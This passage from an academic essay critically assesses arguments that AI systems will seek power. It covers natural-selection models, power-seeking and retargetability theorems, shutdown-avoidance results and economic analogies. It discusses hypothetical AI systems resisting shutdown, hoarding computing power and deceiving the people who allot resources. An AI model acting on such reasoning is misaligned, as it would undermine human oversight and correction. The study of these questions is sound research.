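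Competition is the main support for premises 4 and 5. Hendrycks argues that firms which hand more decisions to AI will beat firms that keep people in charge, and that after months without a mishap they will drop the remaining checks to save money. The agents will get open-ended tasks, bank accounts, and the power to hire and fire. Countries face the same pressure from their military rivals. A careful developer can't prevent this alone, because others will build systems with fewer ethical constraints that outcompete the careful developer's. As evidence, Hendrycks points to the move from Deep Blue, IBM's 1997 chess program, whose rules people could inspect, to language models whose abilities surprise their developers. This history supports the claim that developers will give up safety for performance, but it doesn't show that they will tolerate systems that take resources for themselves.

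Hendrycks argues that although people choose which AI systems to copy, competition dictates their choices, so that "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection". *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) similarly counts the choices of developers, consumers and regulators among the pressures that decide which models survive. But if human choices help determine which systems survive, the selection argument needs an account of what people choose.

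### Cowen's request and the models since

In April 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen complained in a Marginal Revolution blog post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, that Hendrycks had drawn extreme conclusions without a formal model, although evolutionary biology and economics are full of them. Cowen wanted a model with two assumptions. The first was that people, at least early on, will copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, as they already preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. The second was that people can use principal-agent contracts, which set an agent's rewards so that doing what its employer wants is in the agent's interest. If the systems shirked altogether, people might stop investing in them, which would lead back to the first assumption.

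Several models have appeared since. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AI programs that design their successors. People decide how much computing power each program's descendants get, and that amount is the program's fitness. With perfect copying, average fitness can only rise, by the variance in fitness divided by the average. This guarantee fails when successors can differ greatly from their designers. If each program designs a single successor, for instance, fitness can fall towards zero. A weaker guarantee holds if fitness has an upper limit and every program has a fixed minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself. Fitness then concentrates on the highest value the programs can reach. So in this model the classical result depends on a version of premise 2.

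Harris's model also includes a version of Cowen's first assumption, but its result is less reassuring. If people allot computing power by their own judgement, and deceiving them adds to a program's fitness beyond what its real ability contributes, selection favours both ability and deception. Harris suggests allotting computing power by objective tests instead.

Lo and Zhao come closest to what Cowen asked for. Each AI instance in their model either reinvests everything it earns in replication or spends a fraction c of its earnings on a service to humans. Instances of the same lineage share weights and infrastructure, so with probability p per generation a shock hits all of them together. People then restore some instances, choosing a helpful one with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. Because growth compounds, a lineage that loses everything in one shock is finished,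 however fast it grew before. Helping people is a form of insurance. The share of helpful instances in the fastest-growing lineage is

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(h/H)/r

where r = 2s − 1 measures how accurately people direct their help, h is the lineage's ability to restore itself, and H is people's ability to restore it. Values below 0 count as 0, and values above 1 as 1.

Suppose shocks come in 2 per cent of generations and the service costs 5 per cent of earnings. If people never make a mistake and the lineage can't restore itself, selection favours a lineage in which 40 per cent of instances are helpful. If people choose correctly nine times in ten, the figure falls to about 28 per cent. If the lineage can also restore itself a fifth as well as people can, it falls to about 3 per cent.

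Rewards in normal times make a much larger difference. If people also give the instances they pick extra resources worth a fraction B of normal earnings, selection favours a fully helpful lineage whenever rB is at least c. With the same numbers, a reward of 6.25 per cent is enough. So within the model, Cowen was right that people's preferences can reverse the pessimistic conclusion. But Lo and Zhao also find that this may not last, because checking which systems deserve help takes effort and people who don't check share in the benefits. The model still leaves out Cowen's contracts, since no AI system in it weighs up an offer and responds to it.

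A third model, from *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026), applies the replicator equation to three human strategies: using no AI, using it to complement one's own skills, and using it as a substitute for them. Both ways of using AI beat abstaining, but users who substitute can invade a population of users who complement. This lends some support to Hendrycks's view that competition pushes people to hand over their work, though the variants in this model are human strategies, not AI systems.

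Neither Harris nor Lo and Zhao test premise 3. Harris's model defines fitness as the computing power that people allot to a program's descendants, so a program that gains more of it for them is fitter by definition. In Lo and Zhao's model, helpful and self-directed instances earn the same amount before rewards and differ in how they spend it. A system that gathered enormous resources and spent the required fraction on people would count as aligned.

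## Whether either argument needs optimal agents

The original power-seeking theorems concern optimal policies, so they apply to a real system only if it behaves roughly optimally. Turner and colleagues treated optimal policies as a reasonable formal model of highly intelligent agents and left extending the theory to trained policies for later work. The optimality objection to this model has two parts. First, trained systems are not optimal, because they make mistakes and never try most of what they could do. Second, even a system that performed perfectly in training might not have the training reward as its goal. Better training would reduce the mistakes, but it would not necessarily bring the system's goal closer to the reward.

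### How reward works in training

Turner became a leading critic of the theory's treatment of goals. In a 2022 essay, which Turner and Tadepalli cite in their paper, Turner argued that reward is not what a trained agent optimises. The essay covers common methods in which reward directly adjusts a neural network's behaviour by strengthening whatever computations led up to it. This mechanism does not itself make the agent think about reward or want it.

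Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that were active at the time, which mostly concern rubbish and bins. If the robot later works out what the button does, it still has no trained tendency to press it. A robot that cares about tidying even has a reason not to, because pressing the button would strengthen button-pressing and lead the robot to tidy less.

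Turner argued that even though training selects agents for collecting reward, it doesn't follow that training should produce agents that pursue reward. The same reasoning would imply that people mostly want to pass on their genes, because evolution selected them for doing so, but people mostly want other things. Selection for reward is also equally strong selection for anything that always goes along with reward. If the goal is the only red object in every training level, agents that head for red objects do as well as agents that want the reward. The same reply applies to selection among AI systems.

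Proofs that some learning algorithms converge on an optimal policy assume that the learner explores thoroughly, but a robot that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

In a May 2023 note on the blog post, Turner called it practically irrelevant to alignment. In forum comments, Turner regretted the thousands of hours spent on the power-seeking theory and admitted to sometimes fantasising about retracting one or both papers. Turner instead added disclaimers to the 2019 paper and did not take back the proofs, but gave up the assumption that the optimal policy for a reward function is a guide to what training on that reward will produce.

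Turner qualified the argument about reward in 2025. Because language models learn from large amounts of text before reinforcement learning begins, Turner accepted that they might think about reward early enough for training to strengthen those thoughts. Whether they do is an empirical question.

### Retargetability in place of optimality

Turner and Tadepalli dropped the assumption of optimality. Their decision-maker can be anything that takes a parameter setting, such as a utility function, and returns a probability for each set of outcomes. Let A and B be two such sets. In the simplest case, the decision-maker is *retargetable* from A to B if a single fixed way of shuffling the parameters (a permutation) turns every setting that makes A more likely than B into one that makes B more likely than A.

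The proof pairs up members of an orbit, as in the original theorems. By definition, the permutation turns each member that favours A into one that favours B. Because the permutation can be undone, it never turns two different members into the same one, so at least as many members favour B as favour A. The proof does not assume optimality, only that a change of parameters can redirect the choice, so it does not cover a decision-maker that walks into the ghost whatever its utility function.

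Turner and Tadepalli applied four decision rules to the Pac-Man choice between a ghost, a cherry and an apple, with utilities of 10, 5 and 0. A maximiser picks the outcome with the highest utility, and a minimiser picks the lowest. A Boltzmann chooser picks each outcome with a probability proportional to e to the power of its utility, so it usually, but not always, picks the best one. A satisficer picks at random among the outcomes with a utility of at least 3.

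| Rule | Arrangements that favour survival | Ties | Arrangements that favour death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Minimiser | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Boltzmann chooser | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Satisficer | 2 | 4 | 0 |

According to the paper's caption, two thirds of arrangements favour survival under all four rules, but the paper's figures for the satisficer show four ties. The theorem still holds for the satisficer because no arrangement favours death.

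These results depend very little on good decision-making. Averaged over the six arrangements, each rule leads to death exactly a third of the time, as does choosing among the three outcomes with equal probability. The same is true of any rule that depends only on the numbers and not on which outcomes they belong to, because each outcome gets each number equally often across the orbit. The tendency to survive comes from two of the three outcomes involving survival and from the choice to count all six arrangements equally.

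### Leaving the first room

These four rules choose an outcome directly, while a real agent has to learn how to reach one. To study a case closer to learning, Turner and Tadepalli analysed Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores rooms and collects items. The agent can start by going up, down, left or right, or by jumping. A simple learner might try these moves, estimate their rewards and choose the one that looks best. In each orbit, the reward settings that favour the other four moves over going down then outnumber those that favour going down by at least four to one.

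But a tendency over moves differs from a tendency over outcomes. Suppose that every first move except going down the ladder is fatal. A learner rewarded for its moves will still tend to choose a fatal one, because there are four of them. An agent rewarded for where it ends up will tend to go down, staying alive and keeping its options open, because most outcomes lie that way.

Turner and Tadepalli then asked whether an agent would leave the first room. After 1,000 steps, it could end on far more screens by leaving than by staying. For most reward functions, therefore, an agent that can reach whichever final screen has the highest reward will leave.

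For trained agents, they considered rewards for the items on display at the end, and compared learning algorithms of increasing ability. DQN, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to leave the first room under any such reward, so it is not retargetable. A better algorithm might explore three more rooms and find a sword, while the first room has only a key. If this algorithm trains an agent to stay, the key must be worth more than the sword, and swapping their values trains an agent to leave and get the sword. Go-Explore, an algorithm that explores well even when rewards are rare, should be more retargetable still.

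Turner and Tadepalli inferred from this that better training methods will tend to be more retargetable, since a useful method can train agents for many tasks. They predicted that such methods, once good enough, would produce agents that seek power for most settings of the reward. They thought the agents of 2022 were harmless because those agents could not learn the complicated actions needed to resist their designers. They presented parts of this as speculation, including the idea that different rewards would give an advanced agent different internal goals.

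They also said that they did not see how to apply the main theorem to partly observable environments with infinitely many states, and that their results do not prove that anyone will build an AI system that seeks power over the world. They added that the results may not apply, or may be no cause for concern, if the system's goals match human interests, or if its decision-making is not retargetable or is retargetable only over actions. Researchers can test retargetability by changing the reward and seeing what the training process produces, but this does not show which rewards developers will choose.

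### Goals compatible with training

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) assumes that an agent learns some goal, represented as a reward function that can differ from the training reward. Its *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the set includes both a reward for getting the coin and a reward for reaching the end. When researchers moved the coin, the trained agent ignored it and ran to the end.

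Krakovna and Kramar considered an agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. They assumed that the agent can't get from there to any state it saw in training, that no reward is negative, that there are finitely many states and actions, and that the agent cares enough about the future. Training then doesn't constrain the rewards of the states the agent can reach, so swapping those rewards turns one goal compatible with training into another.

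Suppose that shutting down is worth 10, once, and that an agent that stays on can keep returning to a charging station worth 4 a visit. If the visits add up to two after discounting, the station is worth 8 in total and the agent shuts down. If the values 10 and 4 are swapped, the station is worth 20 in total and shutting down is worth 4, so the agent stays on. The same swap works for every state that the agent can revisit often enough for its discounted visits to exceed one. If there are n such states, each goal that leads the agent to shut down has n distinct counterparts that lead it to stay on. So at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in the set lead the agent to avoid shutdown, or 90 per cent if there are nine such states.

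The assumptions about rewards make this result easier to obtain. An agent that shuts down here collects the shutdown state's reward only once, whereas in the earlier theorems it keeps collecting that reward forever. If rewards could be negative, shutting down might also be a way to stop the losses.

Krakovna and Kramar assumed that training picks a goal uniformly at random from the compatible set, which let them turn the share of goals into a probability. Their agent need not optimise the training reward, but it does act optimally for the goal it has learned, both in training and in the new situation. They therefore answered the objection about goals but still assumed an optimal agent. The assumptions they said future work should relax include that the agent learns a goal and that training picks this goal at random.

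In a forum exchange, Turner objected that real networks do not fit this account. Researchers had trained a network to steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese that was always near the top-right corner. In new mazes, the mouse tended to head for that corner, and looked for the cheese once it got there. Most reward functions compatible with that training would produce neither habit, because they can assign any values to the new mazes. The observed behaviour would be very unlikely if the network's reward function were drawn at random from the compatible ones.

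The reply defending the paper was that the compatible set can still predict power-seeking, though it can't predict behaviour in general. That is possible, since an agent might avoid shutdown for many different purposes. But the 90 per cent figure comes from the same random draw that predicts behaviour poorly in the mazes, so it needs independent support.

Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* groups both papers with the original power-seeking theorems. This is reasonable because both still count possibilities. Turner and Tadepalli count parameter settings, and Krakovna and Kramar count goals. Neither count supports a forecast until someone justifies weighting the possibilities equally.

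### Selection without optimisers

Selection arguments do not depend on optimal policies. The right-goers in the hallway, with three successors each, would have taken over even if a policy that no program followed could have left ten. Selection also does not depend on whether a system's goal matches its training reward. If people redirect selection by setting the criteria for growth, much as a change of reward redirects a retargetable learner, the systems still do not have to be optimal.

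Some competence is still necessary. If every agent were trained with DQN and stayed in the first room, selection among them could never favour leaving. If no AI system could rent a server by itself, a system inclined to try would gain nothing by trying. Acquisitive systems have to be competent enough to benefit from their attempts, but they can be far from optimal.

This weak form of the selection argument supports only the conclusion that behaviour that gained resources under past conditions becomes common. We cannot infer from it what the survivors will do when they get an option that none of their ancestors had, such as a new way to prevent their own shutdown. Predicting that would require something like the strong form, in which survivors act as if they were maximising resources or growth. A maximiser takes any opportunity that serves its aim, including an unfamiliar one. Economists have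 argued since the 1950s over whether competition makes firms behave like this.

### Acting as if maximising

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), Armen Alchian pointed out that firms facing an uncertain future cannot know which choice would maximise their profits. Competition still keeps the firms that make profits and removes those that make losses. To survive, a firm has to do better than its actual rivals, but it may still fall far short of the best it could do.

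Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which had petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road would still be moving, and an observer might call them wise and far-sighted. If the petrol then moved to another road, travellers stranded there could set off again, and the pattern of traffic would change although nobody had changed course.

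An economist who knew where the petrol was could predict the traffic without assuming anything about how the travellers reason, and the weak form requires only that. But if the petrol moved, the lucky travellers would carry on until they ran out, whereas maximisers, who are trying to get as far as possible, would turn off to look for it.

Milton Friedman defended the stronger claim in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). He argued that economists may treat firms as if they rationally maximised their expected returns, just as one can predict where leaves grow on a tree by supposing that each leaf seeks the most sunlight. He based part of his case on selection. A firm whose behaviour happens to match a maximiser's will prosper and gain the resources to expand, whether it decides by habit, by chance or in some other way, while other firms will tend to lose resources.

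Sidney Winter's *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964) found several gaps in this reasoning. Selection can work on decision rules only if firms keep them. A firm that decides by chance may act like a maximiser one year and not the next, so its growth does not make maximising behaviour more common. Selection also requires profitable firms to expand, and some may not. Finally, competition tests a rule only under the conditions that occur. If two rules lead to the same output at this year's prices, firms that use them will grow equally fast, even if one rule would be ruinous at other prices.

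This last gap matters most for AI. Suppose two variants behave identically, except that one complies when someone tries to switch it off and the other resists. As long as nobody tries, they grow at the same rate, so selection gives no reason to expect one rather than the other. Turner makes the same point about selection within training with his example of the red object.

The strong form is more plausible when conditions keep changing. Survivors must then have coped with many different situations, and a system that works out how to gain resources in each one may do better than a system with a fixed habit. But such a system must already be among the variants, and the benefits of its flexibility must outweigh the drawbacks of the extra reasoning.

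### When accurate traders survive

Exact results on the strong form exist for financial markets, where a trader's share of total wealth corresponds to a variant's share of the population. In *Evolution and Market Behavior* (1992), Lawrence Blume and David Easley studied traders who follow fixed rules for saving and for dividing their savings among assets that pay out on different events. Among traders who save at the same rate, selection favours those whose wealth grows fastest in the long run, who are the ones maximising the expected logarithm of wealth. The best rule divides savings in proportion to the true probabilities of the events.

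An agent can maximise its objective perfectly and still be wiped out. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, and a trader who knows this can bet on it at even odds. To maximise expected wealth, the trader must stake everything on heads in every round. Expected wealth then grows by 20 per cent a round, but the chance of avoiding ruin for twenty rounds is about one in 27,000. Blume and Easley concluded that being rational is neither necessary nor sufficient for a rule to be fit.

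*If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006) lets traders choose how much to save as well as what to buy. It assumes that the economy's total resources stay within fixed bounds and that traders dislike risk and will go to great lengths to avoid having nothing to consume. It also assumes that markets are complete, meaning traders can bet on or insure against every possible event. Whether a trader survives then depends only on the trader's patience and the accuracy of the trader's beliefs. Among equally patient traders, those with accurate beliefs survive, and those whose beliefs stay wrong eventually lose their share of wealth to them.

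The coin shows how patience and accuracy trade off. One trader believes the true figure of 60 per cent and another believes 50, and each divides their savings in proportion to their beliefs. If they save at the same rate, heads multiplies the ratio of the accurate trader's wealth to the other's by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and tails multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The logarithm of the ratio grows on average by

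0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.020

per round, so the accurate trader ends up with nearly everything. But suppose the accurate trader is less patient and saves 95 per cent of wealth each round, while the mistaken one saves 98 per cent. The difference in saving subtracts about 0.031 per round, which outweighs the gain from accuracy, and the mistaken trader ends up with nearly everything.

Incomplete markets can fail to select for accurate traders, even when all traders are equally patient. If traders cannot bet on an event, an accurate trader cannot profit from other people's mistakes about it. A mistake can even help, because a trader who is too optimistic about the only available asset may save more to buy it, and so accumulate more wealth than an accurate trader who saves less.

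The markets in which AI systems compete for hardware, customers and money are far from complete, and the systems' total resources may be growing quickly. So these results give little reason to expect the survivors to be accurate, let alone optimal. If anything, they support the weak form, because a trader with worse judgement can still win by reinvesting more.

### Selection that lowers average fitness

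Selection need not make the population better off, even when survivors respond perfectly to their rivals. Suppose AI agents meet in random pairs each round to divide computing power. Restrained agents claim only what they need, while grabbing agents claim all they can and waste some of it in conflict. Each number is how many copies an agent can run in the next round.

| | Partner is restrained | Partner grabs |
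|---|---|---|
| Restrained agent | 3 | 1 |
| Grabbing agent | 4 | 2 |

This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Grabbing yields one more copy whatever the partner does, yet two restrained agents do better than two grabbing ones. If a share x of the population is restrained, restrained agents leave 3x + 1(1 − x) = 1 + 2x copies on average, and grabbing agents leave 4x + 2(1 − x) = 2 + 2x. The average fitness is

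x(1 + 2x) + (1 − x)(2 + 2x) = 2 + x

and the replicator equation gives a restrained share of x(1 + 2x)/(2 + x) in the next round. Starting from 90 per cent, the population changes as follows.

| Rounds completed | Restrained share | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 2.90 |
| 5 | 64% | 2.64 |
| 10 | 18% | 2.18 |
| 15 | 1% | 2.01 |

The fitter variant gains share in every round while average fitness falls. This can happen even with perfect copying, because each grabbing agent lowers the fitness of any agent it meets.

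The survivors act as if each were maximising its number of copies, since grabbing is the best reply to any partner. But a single planner who wanted as many AI systems as possible would have made them all restrained. Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments are about what would serve one agent's goals, and an agent in control of all these systems would have no reason to waste computing power on conflict between them. Selection can produce that waste without any agent wanting it, if grabbing is as advantageous as the table assumes.

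## Whether the starting distribution of goals matters

In the simplified hallway, going right is optimal for 12 of the 24 arrangements of rewards. According to the measure objection, the probability that going right is optimal is therefore one half only if all the arrangements are equally likely, and Turner and colleagues concede that they may not be.

The weights matter a great deal. Suppose the designers want the program to be easy to switch off, and this makes each arrangement with the highest number on shutdown nine times as likely as any other. Six arrangements then have a weight of nine and the other 18 have a weight of one, for a total of 72. The program shuts down with probability 54/72, or 75 per cent, and goes right with probability 12/72, or about 17 per cent. With equal weights, these figures were 25 and 50 per cent. A larger environment makes the tendency harder to overturn,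 but a strong enough preference can still do it. With a thousand other stopping places, the designers' preference for shutdown would have to exceed a thousand to one to make shutdown more likely than not.

At the end of their paper, Turner and colleagues write that without prior information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking wherever the symmetry conditions hold. But there is prior information, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Turner and colleagues think designers may still find it hard to pick out members of the orbit that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. That may be true, but it is a claim about how well designers do their job, and the theorems have no premise about designers.

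### The reply that any distribution will do

Defenders of the theorems can reply that the results hold separately in every orbit, and so for any starting distribution over reward functions. Turner and colleagues stress that, for this reason, their results do not depend on uncertainty about what the agent will be rewarded for.

The reply is correct, but a result about an orbit describes all the shuffled versions of a distribution as a group, and the original may be one of the exceptions. Suppose the designers always put the 3 on shutdown and scatter the other numbers at random. Shuffling the places gives an orbit of four distributions, one for each place where the 3 could be. Two of them favour going right, one favours going left and one favours shutting down, as the theorems lead us to expect. The designers' distribution is the one that favours shutdown, so a program with rewards drawn from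 it always shuts down.

A critic can therefore still ask why the members of an orbit should be equally likely. Without an answer, we can't turn the majority in each orbit into a probability.

Thorstad tests the reply on the paper's original hallway. An agent values shutdown at 3, both places in the left room at 2, both places in the right room at 1, and everything else at 0, so it shuts down. Swapping the 3 with one of the 1s would make it go right instead. For a patient agent, shutdown is the single best choice in only about 19 per cent of the arrangements of these eight numbers. But the agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them, so Thorstad calls facts about the rearrangements "motivationally inert".

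Those facts would still matter if the agent could easily have had one of the other arrangements. Its desire to shut down would then be a matter of luck, and a slightly different training run would have produced an agent without it. Thorstad doubts this. Someone who could help an old lady, rob her, blackmail her or murder her might value those outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Of the 24 ways to assign these numbers to the outcomes, 18 give a crime the highest value, and a longer list of crimes would raise the proportion. Yet we don't think a decent person only narrowly avoids crime, because people raised to be decent don't get their values by random assignment.

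Training doesn't assign values at random either, although it is less reliable than this comparison suggests. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and came to value the keys. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. The goal it learned was closely related to the intended one, whereas a random process would have been just as likely to make it value blank walls. So it seems wrong to treat all goals as equally likely here. But the correct probabilities don't necessarily favour the sceptic, since this agent learned to hoard keys.

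### Dreamland and goals about whole histories

Equal weights also depend on how the modeller divides the world into states. Thorstad illustrates this with Dreamland, a large network of states that replaces the shutdown state. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. The agent can move between any two of these states in one step, but it can never leave the network. If Dreamland is large enough, its options include a copy of those in either room, so the theorem about keeping options open implies that most reward functions favour entering it.

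The simplified hallway shows the size of the effect. If each place has a different reward, a single shutdown state is best in a quarter of the possible arrangements of the rewards. If seven dream states replace it, the best place is in Dreamland in 70 per cent of the arrangements, and with 97 dream states the figure is 97 per cent.

This leaves defenders of the theorems with a dilemma. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, then telling AI systems about Dreamland is a simple remedy for shutdown avoidance. If they answer that a sophisticated agent would notice how alike the dream states are and value them similarly, they give up the way of counting that produced the shutdown result.

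The remedy is harder than it sounds, since nobody knows how to build a place that a capable agent can enter but never leave or influence the world from. The other half of the dilemma is more serious. A computer that is switched off can also be in many different physical states, and the modeller chooses to treat them as one. A defender might plausibly reply that the agent won't care about the differences between them, but that is an assumption about the agent's goals.

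Modellers also have to decide what goals can be about. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that the theorems make a fairly specific assumption about final goals, which is that an agent values a history by adding up separate rewards for the states in it. This excludes goals that depend on the history as a whole, such as visiting every room exactly once or keeping a promise.

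Suppose the program makes ten more moves after leaving the hallway, and its goal gives a separate number to each complete history. If a history lists only the places the program visits, there is one history after shutdown, one in the left room and 2^10 = 1,024 in the right room, where each move can end in either of two places. If a history also lists the program's actions, there are 3^10 = 59,049 histories after any first move, because the same three actions are formally available in every state, including shutdown, where they have no effect.

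| What the goal gives numbers to | After shutdown | After going left | After going right | Arrangements that favour going right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final places | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| Histories of places | 1 | 1 | 1,024 | 99.8% |
| Histories of places and actions | 59,049 | 59,049 | 59,049 | 33% |

The hallway is the same in every row. It is reasonable to give no weight to goals that distinguish between the futile actions of a program that has shut down, since such goals would be absurd. But anyone who does this is judging which goals are plausible, and can't then refuse to judge the plausibility of the others.

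### Taking random desires at face value

Gallow set these doubts aside and asked what would follow if an agent's desires really were random. His agent, Sia, assigns a number to every way the world could turn out and chooses the act with the highest expected value. Gallow assumes that the number for each world has the same expected value, that the possible numbers are spread symmetrically around it, and that knowing how much Sia values some worlds reveals nothing about how much it values the others. The worlds are detailed enough to include Sia's own choices, so Sia can care about what it does as well as about the results.

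In a one-off choice between two acts, these assumptions make Sia as likely to prefer leaving resources alone as seizing them, whatever the consequences of each act. Differences appear only when there are at least three acts or the choice comes in stages, and in those cases Gallow finds three biases.

One bias is towards acts that leave less to chance. Suppose the value Sia assigns to each world is drawn from the same bell curve. Sia can choose an act with a certain outcome or either of two coin tosses, each of which leads to one of two other worlds. The expected value of a toss is the average of two values, so it is less often extreme. The certain act is therefore best 36.6 per cent of the time, and each toss 31.7 per cent. The certain act is also worst more often than either toss. In Gallow's own illustration, three acts have probabilities of 38, 33 and 29 per cent of being best.

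Sia also tends to keep its present desires. Suppose it can choose freely between two prizes, or change its desires in a way that will make it take the first prize. If it keeps its desires, it gets the better of two worlds, while changing them leads to a third world. If the values of the three worlds are drawn independently from the same distribution, keeping its desires is better with probability 2/3.

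Finally, Sia tends to make choices that allow more choices later. If it is offered five prizes, one a day, and must take one, waiting on the first day is best four times in five. But this is not a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. All else being equal, it will probably play, because playing can lead to more choices.

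Gallow found no general bias towards survival, better cognition, new technology or more resources, and concluded that the three biases at best weakly support Bostrom's fear that catastrophe is the default outcome. An option can also be unlikely even when a bias favours it. People who pick a number up to a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they will probably pick neither.

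Much of this depends on the assumption that Sia's values for different worlds are independent, which is hard to believe of a real agent. An agent that likes a world with a million paperclips will probably like a world with a million and one. Resources are useful largely because so many goals favor having more of something, and Gallow's model makes such goals vanishingly rare. So the model is a poor test of whether agents with realistic goals would want resources. A better test would have to specify which worlds an agent is likely to value alike, which requires knowing how the agent got its goals.

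### When power predicts a choice

Tarsney makes weaker assumptions. The agent's utility function can come from any distribution that meets three conditions: swapping values between outcomes never changes how likely an assignment is, every region of possible assignments has nonzero probability, and the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent between all outcomes. The values of different outcomes don't have to be independent.

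Tarsney measures power by the set of lotteries an agent can bring about, where a lottery gives each outcome a probability. If one situation offers every lottery that another does, plus others, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, as extra money or computing power might in an idealised case, the agent is almost certain to choose the larger set. The agent will even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to get it.

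Real choices rarely take this form, because gaining one ability usually means giving up another. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what random agents tend to choose. Suppose an agent faces ten possible outcomes. It can rule out one and leave the other nine equally likely, or it can raise the probability of one to 3/12 and leave the others at 1/12 each. An agent that is easy to please might value one outcome at 0 and the rest at 1. Its expected value is 1 if it rules out the bad outcome and 11/12 if it makes a good one more likely. An agent that is hard to please might value one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0. Its expected value is 1/9 if it rules out a bad outcome and 1/4 if it makes its favourite more likely. Which option more agents choose depends on which kind of agent is more common, and Tarsney's conditions don't determine that.

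Instrumental convergence is most predictive when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning that it could bring about almost any outcome it liked. Most goals favour having such power, unless getting it requires great sacrifices or the alternative is already very good. Tarsney contrasts this with a world of many agents, in which even the strongest can't hope for absolute power and pursuing power is very risky. In that world, we may be able to predict relatively little about what agents will do from the fact that power is useful for most goals. Selection arguments describe a world more like the one with many agents, so they get little support from instrumental convergence and have to rely on differences in growth.

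Tarsney also partially defends imprecise weights, on the grounds that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. But that figure comes from treating all rearrangements of an agent's values alike, and Tarsney leaves open whether the goals of real AI systems will be close to random.

### Growth from a small share

Starting weights play a different role in selection. Suppose an acquisitive variant and a restrained variant grow continuously at constant rates, g_A and g_R. Their numbers after t years are their starting numbers multiplied by e^(g_A t) and e^(g_R t). Dividing the first by the second and taking logarithms gives

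ln[N_A(t)/N_R(t)] = ln[N_A(0)/N_R(0)] + (g_A − g_R)t

The logarithm of the ratio therefore rises by the difference in growth rates each year. The variants are equally common when it reaches zero. If the acquisitive variant starts with a share p of the population, this takes

t = ln[(1 − p)/p] / (g_A − g_R)

years. Suppose the growth rates are 5 and 3 per cent a year. Starting from 1 per cent, the acquisitive variant reaches half the population after 4.6/0.02, or about 230 years. Starting from one in a million, it takes 13.8/0.02, or about 690 years. A starting share ten thousand times smaller only triples the wait. If the growth rates differed by 100 percentage points a year, which is conceivable for software, the waits would be about 5 and 14 years.

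The same change in the weights would weaken the theorems' conclusion far more. Under selection, a smaller starting share of acquisitive goals only means that they take longer to become common. In the theorems, if a count of possible goals gave acquisitive ones a probability of 1 per cent, and a critic showed that they were really ten thousand times rarer, the probability would fall to one in a million and stay there.

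Starting shares also have a clearer standard of correctness than weights on merely possible goals, which no obvious fact settles. The shares describe the variants already present in a population, which biologists call its *standing variation*. Because these systems exist, anyone who could test their behaviour could estimate their shares.

### Missing variants, bad luck and temporary advantages

A variant with no members at the start stays at zero, however fast it would have grown. Tarsney rules out the corresponding problem by assuming that every region of possible utility functions has some probability. A real population may not be so varied. A share of one in a million requires at least a million systems, and those systems might all be copies of a dozen models. If each model has equally many copies, each has a share of about 8 per cent, and any behaviour that none of the twelve shows has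 a share of zero. A variant with that behaviour can spread only if retraining or redesign later produces it.

Rare variants can also die out by chance. The equation treats growth as smooth, but a single system may leave no successors even if its variant does well on average. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane showed in *A Mathematical Theory of Natural and Artificial Selection* (1927) that, in a population of constant size, a new variant's chance of escaping early extinction is roughly twice its proportional advantage. If the advantage is 2 per cent, a variant with one copy has a chance of about 4 per cent, one with ten copies has a chance of about a third, and one with a hundred copies is almost certain to escape. While a variant has only a few copies, its chance rises almost in proportion to their number.

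These figures assume that each copy survives or fails independently. If a company withdraws a model, it may remove every copy at once, so a model with a million copies may be little more likely to survive than a model with one.

The growth advantage must also last. The shares depend on the difference in growth rates added up over time, so a bad period for acquisitive systems can undo a good one. Suppose the advantage of two percentage points disappears after a century because regulators or rivals have adapted. The ratio of the acquisitive variant to the other will have grown by a factor of e^2, or about 7.4. An acquisitive variant that began at 1 per cent of the population will have about 7 per cent, and one that began at one in a million will still have less than one in a hundred thousand. Over a period this short, the starting share matters almost as much as the weights do in the theorems.

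The absolute growth in the example also could not continue for 690 years, since 5 per cent a year would multiply the acquisitive variant by about 10^15. The shares depend only on the difference between the growth rates, so they would change in the same way if one variant grew slowly while the other shrank. But acquisitive systems would then be gaining resources largely at the expense of others, who would have a reason to stop them.

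### Survivors with different goals

Systems with different final goals may behave the same way while expanding. If so, the last term in the equation is zero, and the ratio between them never changes.

Kind goals need not slow a system's expansion. In the 2012 essay *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading*, Carl Shulman considered whether competition to settle space would eliminate civilisations that care about happiness. A civilisation that wants to fill the universe with happy lives can expand first and create most of those lives later. If it is patient, it loses little by waiting, so it can spread almost as fast as one that wants only to spread.

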